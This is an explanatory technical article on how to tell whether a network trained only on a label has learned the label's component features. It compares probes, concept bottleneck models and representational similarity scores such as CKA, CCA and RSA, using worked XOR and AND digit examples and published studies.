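# Comparing Label-Only Networks with Networks Trained on the Component Features

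## What is being compared, and what would the comparison show?

An artificial neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer uses weights to turn the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, and training adjusts the weights until the network's output matches the label on each training example. Many labels depend on several simpler features of the input, called components. For example, radiologists grade knee arthritis partly by whether an X-ray shows bone spurs and how far the joint space has narrowed. A network trained only on the grade gets no labels for bone spurs. It may still learn to detect them, since this helps predict the grade, or it may predict the grade some other way. Its accuracy doesn't show which of these happened, but researchers can investigate by training a second network directly on the components and checking whether the first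 resembles it internally.

The difference shows up when conditions change. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network can get every stop right with a single internal signal for "red light" that also fires for pedestrians. If a new rule lets the car proceed in an emergency as long as nobody is on the street, the car may drive on with a pedestrian in front of it, because the signal does not distinguish pedestrians from red lights.

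A smaller example uses images of two handwritten digits side by side, each a 0 or a 1. Component A is the left digit and component B is the right digit. The two are independent, and each is 1 half the time. One possible label is "A and B" (AND), which is 1 for a quarter of the images. The other is "exactly one of A and B" (exclusive or, or XOR), which is 1 for half of them. Someone who knew only the AND label could guess A correctly three times in four, while the XOR label alone gives no information about A.

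### The networks and the layer

The label-only network trains only on the images and either the AND or the XOR label. The component-supervised network trains on the same images, but its targets are the values of A and B, and it never receives the label. A multitask network has several outputs on top of shared layers. Here those outputs are A and B, with or without the label, so a component-supervised network that outputs both components is also a multitask network. If the label is added as a third output, it is not computed from the other two, so editing a predicted component does not change the predicted label, as Koh, Nguyen and colleagues point out in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020).

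In a concept bottleneck model, the first part, *g*, maps an image *x* to predicted values of the components, and the second part, *f*, computes the label from those values alone, so the prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)). Koh and colleagues train the two parts independently, sequentially or jointly. Joint training minimises the label error plus λ times the component error. When λ is zero, the result is a label-only network. As λ grows, the first part approaches a component-supervised network. In principle, then, the two networks being compared are the ends of a range set by λ. In practice, the predicted values can carry information beyond the named components, which complicates the use of a bottleneck model as a reference.

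The untrained network has the same architecture but random weights. It is included because random layers still keep information about an image, and anything this network has in common with the component-supervised one cannot be the result of learning. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) gave an untrained AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter. They could recover either letter from its last convolutional layer more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by guessing.

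To compare the two networks at a particular layer, researchers feed both the same images and record the layer's activations as a matrix for each network, with one row per image and one column per unit. This matrix is the layer's representation. The rows of the two matrices correspond because the images are the same, but the columns need not correspond or even be equal in number.

Comparisons usually use a late layer. Hermann and Lampinen used the final hidden layer of their small networks and several upper layers of their image networks. Early layers still hold most of the image whatever the network was trained on, so two networks will have a lot in common there even if their training targets differ. The training target has more effect on layers closer to the output. In Hermann and Lampinen's AlexNets, features that were irrelevant to the target became harder to recover from one layer to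 the next.

### What "learned" can mean

The standard tool for examining a layer is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict A from that layer's activations while the network itself stays frozen. If the probe does well on images it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about A. Whether this means the network has learned A depends on which of three senses of "learned" is intended.

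A component is *decodable* if some probe, however complicated, can recover it. This is a weak condition. Even the raw pixels meet it, because a good digit classifier can read the left digit from the image. A component is *explicit* if a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and applies a threshold, can recover it. The next layer also starts from weighted sums, so an explicit component is directly available to it. A component is *used* if it causally affects the network's label, so changing the activations as if A had been different should change the label accordingly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for analysing networks, describes decodability as a coarse, correlational claim compared with claims about what the computation uses. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) call a pattern of activity a representation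 of something only if researchers can reliably decode the content and intervening on it changes behaviour in the expected way.

With the AND label, all three can hold at once. Suppose the last hidden layer represents both components explicitly, with one unit for A and one for B, and the output fires when their sum exceeds 1.5. Setting the A unit to zero on an image of two 1s then flips the label, as it should.

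Now suppose the label is XOR. One hidden unit carries B, the other carries the XOR, and the output copies the second unit. B is explicit, and earlier layers used it to compute the XOR, but editing the copy that the probe finds does not change the output. A is decodable because it equals 1 exactly when the two units disagree, but it is not explicit because no weighted sum and threshold classifies more than three of the four combinations correctly.

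A component can also contribute to the label but be partly missing from the layer researchers examine. The table below gives the hidden activations of two small hand-built networks that receive A and B directly and compute XOR without error. Their hidden units are ReLUs, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In the difference network, the units compute max(0, A − B) and max(0, B − A), and the output adds them. In the sum network, they compute max(0, A + B) and max(0, A + B − 1), and the output subtracts twice the second from the first.

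| A | B | AND | XOR | Difference network | Sum network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |

The difference network gives the same activations for two 0s as for two 1s, so A can't be recovered from them when the digits match. In the sum network, A can't be recovered when the digits differ. The best possible probe for A on either hidden layer is right 75% of the time, even though both networks depend on A for every answer.

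Trained networks show the same gaps. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted linear probes for people's birth years to Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023. They then copied the value along the probe's direction from one person's prompt into another's and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved to match. The ordinary least-squares probe fitted the birth years best, yet copying along its direction left an error of 13.7, the same as doing nothing. A probe with a penalty on large weights fitted less well and cut the error to 7.1. So the model did use something like birth year, but not along the direction that decoded it best. Emneby and colleagues fitted and scored these probes on the same 8,000 prompts, and with 4,096 activations per prompt, some of the good fit must be noise. However, they found the same split in a small transformer for which they could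 enumerate every input, which rules out sampling noise there.

The mismatch between what probes can read and what affects a network's answer runs in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects. These networks keep a separate vector for each patch of the image. In the middle layers, probes could barely read the count from the vectors for patches that contained objects, but swapping those vectors between images could change the answer. In the final layers, probes could easily read the count from the vectors for those patches, but swapping them had no effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports only a weak overlap between the features that a probe weights most heavily and the features that the model's output is sensitive to.

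### Right labels without the components

A network may also get the label right without using any of the components. It may instead rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label is meant to depend on. If every training image with two 1s had a grey margin, a network could learn the AND label from the margin and ignore the digits. Koh and colleagues tested for this with photographs of birds, pasting each species onto its own kind of background for training and reshuffling the backgrounds for testing. The label-only network misclassified 63% of these test images, compared with 17.5% of the ordinary photographs. The concept bottleneck models, trained on attributes such as wing colour that many species share, did better but still misclassified 48 to 50%.

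Networks that have named slots for the components but train only on the label can fail in a different way. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, ran exactly the XOR task with handwritten digits. Their network classified each digit, and a fixed XOR rule turned the two classifications into the label. The network learned to predict the label in all 20 training runs, but in 11 of them it classified every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, which leaves the XOR unchanged. Researchers call such a wrong assignment a reasoning shortcut.

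How serious these problems are depends on the question. Swapping two names destroys no information, so a probe trained on the true values of A would recover them perfectly from the swapped network. An ordinary label-only network also has no named slots to get wrong. For a comparison of representations, the merged signal for pedestrians and red lights is worse, because the network may no longer distinguish the two.

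The label alone does not determine how much information about the component features a network keeps. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four clusters of inputs into two classes. During training, groupings of the clusters other than the trained one became easier to decode in networks with ReLU units and harder to decode in networks with tanh units, which level off at both ends. The trained label was easy to decode in both.

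### The inference and its converse

The comparison relies on the inference that a label-only network has learned the components if it resembles a network that has learned them. This inference holds only if the resemblance comes from the components. The resemblance could instead come from the images that both networks process, which is why an untrained network is included. It could also come from one component that dominates the score while the other is missing.

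People also assume the converse, often without stating it, that a network that has learned the components will resemble the component-supervised one, so a low score means it has not learned them. The difference network and the sum network give reason to doubt this. Both compute XOR from A and B, but neither hidden layer can be converted into the other without loss, because each discards information that the other keeps. Ordinary training produces the same kind of variety. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR from random starting weights and obtained six distinct solutions. These fell into two families, and how close inputs lay to one another in one family was almost uncorrelated with how close they lay in the other. These are about the smallest networks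 that can do the task, so the result doesn't show how often larger ones diverge like this, but it does show that a low score isn't proof that a network has failed to learn the components.

Comparing how well the two kinds of network perform would not test either claim. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (Opsahl and Antun, 2024) compares the label accuracy of a label-only network, a concept bottleneck model, and a classifier that received the true component values instead of the image. This comparison measures how useful the components are for the task, but it does not show what the label-only network contains.

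One of three ways to test the resemblance itself is to train the same kind of probe on both networks. The reference network then provides a scale for judging the probe's score. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. An untrained network gives a baseline, and a network trained directly on the component gives what he calls a skyline. Koh and colleagues made a similar comparison on knee X-rays. Their networks predicted the arthritis grade about equally well, with typical errors of 0.44 for the label-only network and 0.42 to 0.44 for the bottleneck networks, on a scale from 0 to 3. Linear probes on the label-only network recovered the clinical components with an error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the values read directly from the bottlenecks. The components were therefore less explicit in the label-only network, but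 a linear probe can't show whether they were absent or only mixed with other information.

Researchers can also compare the networks through transfer, in one of two ways. They can reuse the label-only network's layers to predict A and B and measure how well this works, or they can use stitching, which joins that network's early layers to the component-supervised network's late layers through a small trained connection. Success shows that the layers are a good starting point for predicting the components. Neither transfer nor a probe shows that the label-only network used the components to predict its own label.

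The remaining way to compare the networks is to compute a similarity score from their two activation matrices. This single number measures the extent to which images with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other. Computing it requires neither the values of A and B nor a new classifier.

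## How do representational similarity scores compare two networks?

The units of two networks need not correspond, so subtracting one activation matrix from the other doesn't give a meaningful comparison. A similarity score must not depend on the order of the units, and the common scores differ mainly in which other changes leave them unaffected. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed one of the most widely used scores for comparing networks, linear centred kernel alignment (linear CKA).

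### Building linear CKA

This example uses one image for each of the four combinations of digits. The reference is an idealised component-supervised network whose layer has two units, one equal to A and one equal to B. Y is the reference network's activation matrix, and X is the activation matrix of the network compared with it.

The calculation starts by centring the activations, subtracting each unit's average over the four images. A's unit has the values 0, 0, 1, 1, which become the centred column *a* = (−½, −½, ½, ½). B's unit has the values 0, 1, 0, 1, which become the centred column *b* = (−½, ½, −½, ½).

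The next step is to multiply the centred activations of each pair of units, one from each network, image by image and add up the results. The sum is zero when the two units are uncorrelated and far from zero when they rise and fall together or in opposition. Here *a* with itself and *b* with itself each give 1, and *a* with *b* gives 0. The matrix YᵀX holds the sums for all pairs, and the sum of its squared entries is ‖YᵀX‖², the square of its Frobenius norm.

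This total would grow if every activation in one network doubled, so the final step divides it by the corresponding totals for each network with itself:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The score is 0 if no unit in one network correlates with any unit in the other, and 1 if a rotation and a change of overall scale turn one representation into the other.

Comparing images instead of units gives the same number. Each entry of XXᵀ is the dot product of one network's activations for two images, which is large when those activations are alike. Multiplying XXᵀ and YYᵀ entry by entry and adding up the results gives exactly ‖YᵀX‖². CKA therefore measures how well the two networks' image-to-image similarities line up, without matching their units. XXᵀ and YYᵀ are kernel matrices, which is where the "K" in CKA comes from. The centred version comes from *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on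 Centered Alignment* (2012), which used it to compare kernels for other learning methods.

Kornblith and colleagues also rewrote the formula in a way that shows what drives the score. The activations of a layer vary more in some directions than in others, and it is always possible to pick out a set of uncorrelated directions ordered by variance. Statisticians call them principal components, which has nothing to do with components such as A and B, so "principal directions" is less confusing here. Let λᵢ be the variance along direction *i* in X, μⱼ the variance along direction *j* in Y, and rᵢⱼ the correlation between the two across images. Then:

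CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ rᵢⱼ² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² × √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

Each pair of directions, one from each network, adds its squared correlation, multiplied by both variances, to the score. A direction with little variance therefore adds little, even if it perfectly matches a direction in the other network.

### A component that hardly counts

Suppose one network encodes only A, and three others encode both components without error but with different amplitudes for A. The table gives each network's CKA with the reference (*a*, *b*), for which ‖YᵀY‖ is √2.

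| Network | Activations | ‖YᵀX‖² | ‖XᵀX‖ | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | *a* | 1 | 1 | 1 / √2 = 0.707 |
| Both, equal amplitude | *a*, *b* | 1 + 1 = 2 | √(1 + 1) = 1.414 | 2 / 2 = 1 |
| Both, A three times larger | 3*a*, *b* | 9 + 1 = 10 | √(81 + 1) = 9.055 | 10 / 12.81 = 0.781 |
| Both, A ten times larger | 10*a*, *b* | 100 + 1 = 101 | √(10,000 + 1) = 100.005 | 101 / 141.43 = 0.714 |

A linear probe can read B perfectly from the last three networks, because it only has to give B's unit enough weight. But when A has ten times the amplitude of B, the similarity score is only 0.007 higher than for a network without B, and run-to-run variation would probably hide a gap that small. In general, when A has *s* times the amplitude of B, the score is (*s*² + 1) / √(2(*s*⁴ + 1)). For large *s*, B adds roughly 0.7/*s*² to the score.

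Duplicate units can cause the same imbalance as larger activations. Nine identical copies of the A unit have the same effect on CKA as one unit with three times the amplitude, since both multiply A's contribution to XXᵀ by nine. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that, more generally, two networks can match closely under a linear map and still get a low score from RSA, a relative of CKA described below. It proposes splitting the table of image similarities into a core that the task determines and a remainder that reflects factors such as redundancy.

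The error is worse when the imbalance is in the reference. Training a network on the components does not force its hidden layer to give A and B equal variance. If A has three times the amplitude of B in the reference, a network that encodes only A scores 9/√82, or 0.994. At ten to one, it scores 0.99995. A reader would conclude from that score that the label-only network had learned both components, when it had learned only A.

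The score also depends on the number of components. If the reference has *k* uncorrelated components of equal variance, a network that encodes *m* of them equally and nothing else scores √(*m*/*k*). Encoding one component out of two gives 0.71, and encoding nine out of ten gives 0.95. A network can therefore score high against a long list of components without encoding all of them.

Extra content lowers the score instead. Suppose the network with equal amplitudes has a third unit that carries something unrelated to either digit, such as stroke thickness. CKA falls from 1 to 0.816 if the third unit has the same amplitude as the others, and to 0.155 if it has three times their amplitude, although A and B are as easy to read as before. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a general bound for strong irrelevant noise spread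 over many units. CKA between otherwise identical representations then falls to at most the order of √(*k*/*P*), where *k* is the number of dimensions in the original representation and *P* is the number of inputs.

### The other common scores

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) comes from neuroscience. Researchers measure the similarity or distance between every pair of inputs within each network, then correlate the two resulting lists of values (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, 2023). The original version used correlations between activation patterns and then a rank correlation between the lists, while other versions use Euclidean distances. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) notes that RSA and linear CKA are closely related, since both in essence compare XXᵀ with YYᵀ.

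*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the units in X and a weighted sum of the units in Y that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until it has one pair for each dimension of the narrower representation. The score is the average of these correlations or of their squares. Because the weights can take any size, a feature's amplitude doesn't affect the score.

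*Singular vector CCA* (SVCCA) is based on the idea that directions with little variance are mostly noise. It first discards them, usually keeping enough principal directions to account for 99% of the variance, and then applies CCA to the directions that remain.

*Procrustes distance* is the difference that remains between X and Y after rotating or reflecting one to match the other as closely as possible. Its square is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*, where the asterisk marks the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Researchers usually scale both matrices to the same overall size before computing the distance. The corresponding similarity, called normalised Bures similarity, is ‖XᵀY‖\* / (‖X‖ × ‖Y‖) and runs from 0 to 1.

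A constant shift in the activations changes none of these scores, if researchers centre the data where the method requires it. The next table lists the other changes that leave each score the same, along with the scores for three of the example networks. The RSA row uses Euclidean distances and a rank correlation, and the CCA and SVCCA rows use squared correlations.

| Score | Ignores rotation | Ignores uniform scaling | Ignores any invertible linear map | A only | Both, A 3× | Both, A 10× |
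|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no | 0.707 | 0.781 | 0.714 |
| Procrustes, as a similarity | yes | yes | no | 0.707 | 0.894 | 0.774 |
| RSA | yes | yes | no | 0.5 | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | only if it keeps the same directions | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ignoring rotation is right for this purpose, because a component may lie along any direction in the layer and need not have its own unit. The scores differ in the column on invertible linear maps. Stretching A's axis tenfold is such a map, so CCA scores the stretched network as identical to the reference, while CKA and Procrustes do not. CCA gives the right result for the two stretched networks if the question is whether a linear probe could read B.

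CCA gives the wrong score for the network with only A, though. That network has a single unit, so CCA computes only one correlation, which is perfect, and the missing B doesn't lower the average. With a second unit carrying something unrelated, the score would drop to 0.5. SVCCA gives the same result, but at ten to one it wrongly discards B before the comparison, because A alone accounts for 100/101 of the variance, or 99.01%, which meets the usual cut-off.

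RSA seems to do best, but its score is sensitive to noise when the amplitude ratio is large. The score for the stretched networks stays at 0.866 for any ratio above one because the rank correlation depends only on the order of the distances. At ten to one, two images that differ only in A are 10 apart and two that differ in both digits are 10.05 apart. A little noise would mix up the order of these distances, and the score would fall towards 0.5, the score of the network without B.

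### Why not ignore every linear map?

Raghu and colleagues argued for ignoring invertible linear maps between representations when they introduced SVCCA, as Klabunde and colleagues report. A following linear layer can undo any such map, so the map need not change what the network does.

Kornblith and colleagues object on practical grounds. They prove that if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, any score with this invariance gives the same result for every full-rank representation. Comparing 1,000-unit layers on 500 images could therefore be uninformative. They also point out that gradient descent, the usual training method, is sensitive to scale and learns along high-variance directions first. Networks trained from different random weights, they add, tend to share their largest principal directions. A score that discards scale can't distinguish two networks that match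 only in their high-variance directions from two that match only in their low-variance ones.

The main experiment compared ten image-recognition networks with the same ten-layer architecture but different random starting weights. Each score was used to find, for every layer in one network, the most similar layer in another. With CKA, this was the layer at the same depth 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% and 10.6% for the two versions of CCA and at most 15.1% for SVCCA. CKA's advantage was much less clear on transformers, the architecture behind language models, where all the scores had some success and the mean squared CCA score was among the best.

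Later work found that CKA, though stable, can miss changes that reduce a network's accuracy. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted principal directions from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with the smallest. They counted the damage as detected once a score showed a larger difference than is usual between two BERTs trained from different random seeds. CKA detected it only after 97% of the directions had been deleted. By then, the accuracy of a probe that classified sentences as positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. Procrustes distance detected the damage at about 85% deleted, when the probe's accuracy was 70%. A weighted form of CCA detected it at about 55%, but failed a different test by rating the seventh layers of two BERTs that differed only in their seeds as further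 apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network.

*Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeated the deletion test on ResNet-18, an image network, and found an average threshold of 99% for CKA. In *Geometric Stability* (2026), removing the leading direction of synthetic data changed CKA sharply. CKA stayed above 0.999 when a little noise was added outside the directions that explained 90% of the variance. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that CKA between nearby layers of the Llama-2 chat models depended largely on the top three principal directions.

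Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) explain this mathematically in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*. They replace one principal direction of a dataset with noise of equal variance and compare the result with the original. CKA falls by that direction's share of the sum of squared variances, and normalised Bures similarity falls by its share of the sum of unsquared variances. For the ten-to-one network, replacing B with noise leaves CKA at 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999, and Bures similarity at 100/101, or 0.990. A variant that converts the Bures value into an angle is more sensitive near the top of the range and falls to 0.91.

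Cloos and colleagues also started with random noise and adjusted it until its similarity score with recordings from monkeys' brains was close to 1. In one dataset, monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Even when the CKA score was near-perfect, a decoder trained on the optimised data was less accurate at identifying which of the two the monkey was attending to than a decoder trained on the real recordings. This is direct evidence that a high CKA score can coexist with weak encoding of a task variable, though the optimised data are artificial and the mismatch may be less extreme in trained networks.

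CKA remains useful for broader comparisons. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) tested which scores could separate known families of models and regions of the brain. RSA and linear CKA were among the most reliable, and CCA-type scores were much weaker. Separating families depends on the networks' dominant structure, so success on this test doesn't establish that a score can detect whether a label-only network has learned B, which may depend on a direction with 1% of the variance. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that uncorrected CKA also depends heavily on the ratio between the number of images and the number of units, even for random data. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) finds that CKA falls when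 researchers sample only some of the units.

### Similarity as average decodability

A similarity score might give indirect evidence about components, since a probe should be able to decode similar information from two networks with similar activations. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) work out the exact relationship between similarity scores and decodable information in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*.

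Harvey and colleagues start with a target *z*, a list of one number per image, such as the centred values of B. For each network, they find the weighted sum of units, or readout, that best lines up with *z*, subject to a penalty on large weights. With the penalty that corresponds to linear CKA, the best readout from X is proportional to XXᵀ*z* and the best readout from Y to YYᵀ*z*. The dot product of the two readouts measures how much the networks agree about that target. They then average this dot product over random targets whose values on different images are uncorrelated and have equal variance. After normalisation, the average equals linear CKA. Penalising the size of the readout instead of the weights gives the CCA score based on squared correlations.

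The readouts behind CKA differ from those of an ordinary probe. For the target *a* + *b*, the readout from the ten-to-one network is proportional to 100*a* + *b*, which is almost entirely A. Ordinary regression would give the two units weights of 0.1 and 1 and recover the target exactly.

Averaging makes B even harder to detect. In the ten-to-one network, the dot product is 100 for the target *a*, 1 for the target *b*, and 0 for any target uncorrelated with both. These add up to the 101 in the numerator of CKA, so B accounts for less than 1% of it. With real images, the average also includes everything else the two layers have in common. Given 10,000 images, the possible targets span 10,000 dimensions, and A and B take up two of them. If both networks represent stroke thickness with high variance, that similarity raises the average whether or not they represent B similarly.

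For the target *b*, the ten-to-one network's readout correlates perfectly with the reference's, while the network that encodes only A produces no readout. The CKA scores of the ten-to-one and A-only networks differed by only 0.007.

Using the worst case instead of the average doesn't fix the general score. Harvey and colleagues show how to compute the target on which two networks agree least. But whenever the images outnumber the units of both networks combined, some target is uncorrelated with everything in either layer, so the minimum is zero or lower even for two identical networks. Procrustes distance is stricter than the average, but it still describes only average agreement. A small distance guarantees that the readouts differ little on average, but they can also differ little on average when the distance is large, if the differences are spread over many directions.

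A guarantee that holds for every target needs a different definition of similarity. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines similarity by the information about a target that each representation makes available. Under that definition, two networks that are similar with respect to the whole input are also similar with respect to anything computed from it, including A and B. Requiring similarity with respect to the whole input is too strict here, because a label-only network may have learned both components but discarded stroke thickness, which a component-supervised network happened to keep.

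Harvey and colleagues suggest choosing the target in advance when a comparison is meant to test a hypothesis. For the digit networks, the targets would be A and B, each tested separately. Researchers would then need the component values, which CKA does not require.

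## What score can a network get without having learned the components?

A CKA of 0.6 between a label-only network and a component-supervised network could be strong evidence that the label-only network learned the components, or no evidence at all. To interpret it, researchers need a floor, which is the score of a network that has not learned the components, and a ceiling, which is the score between two networks that both have. Researchers can calculate the floor for an ideal case of the digit images, but they have to measure it for trained networks, where several things besides the label can raise it.

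### The floor set by the label

Suppose the last hidden layer of a label-only network encodes only the label, a state that researchers call neural collapse and that classifiers approach when trained for long enough. X then has a single column. The AND label is 0, 0, 0, 1 on the four images, and subtracting its average of ¼ gives the centred column *l* = (−¼, −¼, −¼, ¾). The reference still has the columns *a* and *b*.

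Multiplying *l* by *a* image by image and adding up the results gives ⅛ + ⅛ − ⅛ + ⅜ = ½, and *l* with *b* also gives ½. The three parts of the formula are therefore:

- ‖YᵀX‖² = (½)² + (½)² = ½
- ‖XᵀX‖ = *l* · *l* = ¾
- ‖YᵀY‖ = √2

CKA is ½ / (¾ × √2), or 0.471. So a network that encodes only whether both digits are 1 gets almost half the maximum score.

For XOR, the label is 0, 1, 1, 0 and the centred column is (−½, ½, ½, −½). Its products with *a* are ¼, −¼, ¼ and −¼, which add up to zero. Its products with *b* also add up to zero, so CKA is 0.

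The difference comes from how well a weighted sum of the components predicts the label. If the reference has *k* uncorrelated components of equal variance, a network with only the label scores *R*²/√*k*, where *R*² is the share of the label's variance that linear regression on the components explains. For AND, *R*² is ⅔. For XOR, it is zero, because neither digit alone helps predict the label. If the label were the number of 1s in the image, *R*² would be 1 and the score would rise to 0.71, even though a network that represents only this number can't tell which digit is the 1 when there is just one. For the AND of three digits, the score is 0.25.

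The score also depends on what the reference outputs. If a multitask reference outputs the label as well as A and B, its late layers may carry the label as a third column. For AND, this column adds (¾)² to ‖YᵀX‖², raising it to 1.0625. The squared entries of YᵀY add up to 1 + 1 + (¾)² + 4 × (½)² = 3.5625, where the last term comes from the label's overlap with A and B. The square root is 1.887, so CKA is 1.0625 / (0.75 × 1.887), or 0.751.

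The next table gives the scores of four ideal layers against references with and without a label column. Every unit takes values from 0 to 1.

| Content of the layer | AND, reference (A, B) | AND, reference (A, B, label) | XOR, reference (A, B) | XOR, reference (A, B, label) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.471 | 0.751 | 0 | 0.577 |
| A only | 0.707 | 0.662 | 0.707 | 0.577 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.937 | 1 | 0.816 |
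| A, B and label | 0.937 | 1 | 0.816 | 1 |

When the AND reference includes the label, a network that encodes only the label scores higher than one that encodes A perfectly. The gap between encoding only the label and encoding both components also shrinks, from 0.53 to 0.19.

Adding a label output doesn't always have this effect. For AND, the output can compute the label directly from A and B, so the reference may not need a separate label column, and the floor could stay at 0.47. The output can't compute XOR directly from A and B, so the layer before it must contain something besides A and B, and the floor must rise above zero.

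The choice of test images also changes the floor. If researchers balance the AND label by using three images of two 1s for every image of each other combination, the floor against (A, B) rises from 0.47 to 0.69. If A is 1 in 80% of the images and B is 1 in half of them, the XOR floor rises from 0 to 0.30, because B now predicts the label. Researchers should therefore recalculate the floor for their own test images.

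Other scores have their own floors. For AND, squared-correlation CCA gives 0.67 and the Procrustes similarity gives 0.58, while both give 0 for XOR.

### An early test on language models

Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, used a floor and a ceiling in an early version of this comparison. Their label-only network was a language model trained on 227 million words of Wikipedia to predict the next word. It was a two-layer LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one word at a time. Transformers have since largely replaced such networks. Saphra and Lopez wanted to know when during training the model learned grammatical and other categories that nobody had labelled for it.

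The reference networks were taggers, smaller LSTMs trained to predict a tag for the next word instead of the word itself. One set of taggers learned parts of speech, with either 17 or 36 classes. Another learned semantic tags, which distinguish such things as the different functions of a comma. The topic tagger predicted which of 100 Wikipedia articles the text came from. After each of the language model's 50 passes through its training data, Saphra and Lopez computed SVCCA between its layers and those of each finished tagger.

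They estimated the ceiling by comparing the language model with a second one that had the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. The score rose during training but levelled off near 0.64, so they didn't expect any tagger to score higher. They estimated the floor by training taggers on randomly shuffled tags. These taggers scored above zero, probably because the structure of the text shapes a network's activations even when its targets are random.

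In the recurrent layers, the language model was most similar to the tagger for the 17 parts of speech, and semantic tags scored lower. Topic scored lowest and took longest to settle. Its score was consistently below its own floor, meaning that the language model resembled a network trained on random topics more than one trained on real topics. Saphra and Lopez's explanation is that early in training, the language model discarded the wider context needed to identify the topic, then recovered some of it.

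Another possible explanation is that a tagger trained on shuffled tags, with no useful category to learn, may keep more general information about the text, which the language model may also keep. Suppose a layer encodes A and three unrelated properties of the image, all with equal amplitude. Its CKA is 0.5 with a reference that encodes only A, and 0.87 with a reference that encodes only the other three properties. A real component can therefore score below a shuffled-target floor even when the network encodes it perfectly. SVCCA weighs directions differently from CKA, but the same ambiguity applies to the topic result.

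The topic tagger was also a weak reference. It named the right article only 36% of the time, compared with 5% for the shuffled version, so much of its layer may have had little to do with topic. The taggers for parts of speech and semantic tags were right 50 to 55% of the time. The 17-class tagger and the topic tagger were trained on Wikipedia articles from the language model's training data, while the others were trained on a different corpus. Saphra and Lopez repeated the comparison on text from that corpus and found somewhat higher scores, but not enough to change their conclusions.

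Saphra and Lopez argue that comparing networks in this way is better than probing. A probe on random word vectors can do as well as one on a trained layer if it has enough examples to memorise each word's usual tag. In their tests, probe accuracy barely changed during training while the language model improved considerably. They also argue that a probe may fail simply because it has the wrong form to read what a recurrent layer encodes, whereas comparing one LSTM layer with another avoids this mismatch. Their method also needs only one tagger for all 50 stages, and the comparison can run on text without tags.

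The practical advantages are real, but the flat probe curves are weaker evidence than Saphra and Lopez suggest. They also conclude that the model learns part of speech early, and if so, a probe for it should level off early. The SVCCA score kept changing, but it responds to everything in the two layers, so a change shows only that the layers became more or less alike. A probe at least targets the category in question. Memorisation affects both methods, which is why the taggers trained on shuffled tags scored above zero.

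The results also depended on what the reference had to predict. When Saphra and Lopez compared the same language model with taggers for the current word instead of the next word, its similarity to the 17-class tagger dropped sharply, and the 36-class tagger became the most similar. Kornblith and colleagues later found that SVCCA often fails to match corresponding layers across random seeds, which is another reason not to rely on small differences between these scores.

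Two language models share much more than parts of speech, so the ceiling of 0.64 is not the score to expect from two networks that share only this category. Two taggers with different seeds would be a better comparison. Dividing a score by its ceiling is also risky. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) describes a case from work on brain recordings, where training was meant to make different people's representations more similar. As the weight on this goal increased, the average RSA score fell from 0.153 to 0.135, but the estimated ceiling fell by 0.074, so the score got closer to the ceiling even though agreement got worse. Reporting the score, floor and ceiling separately avoids mistaking such a change for an improvement.

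### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Even networks that have learned nothing can score high, because they receive the same images. Nearly identical photographs usually produce similar activations in any network, at least in the early layers, and very different ones usually don't. CKA and RSA compare networks by how similar the activations for different images are within each network.

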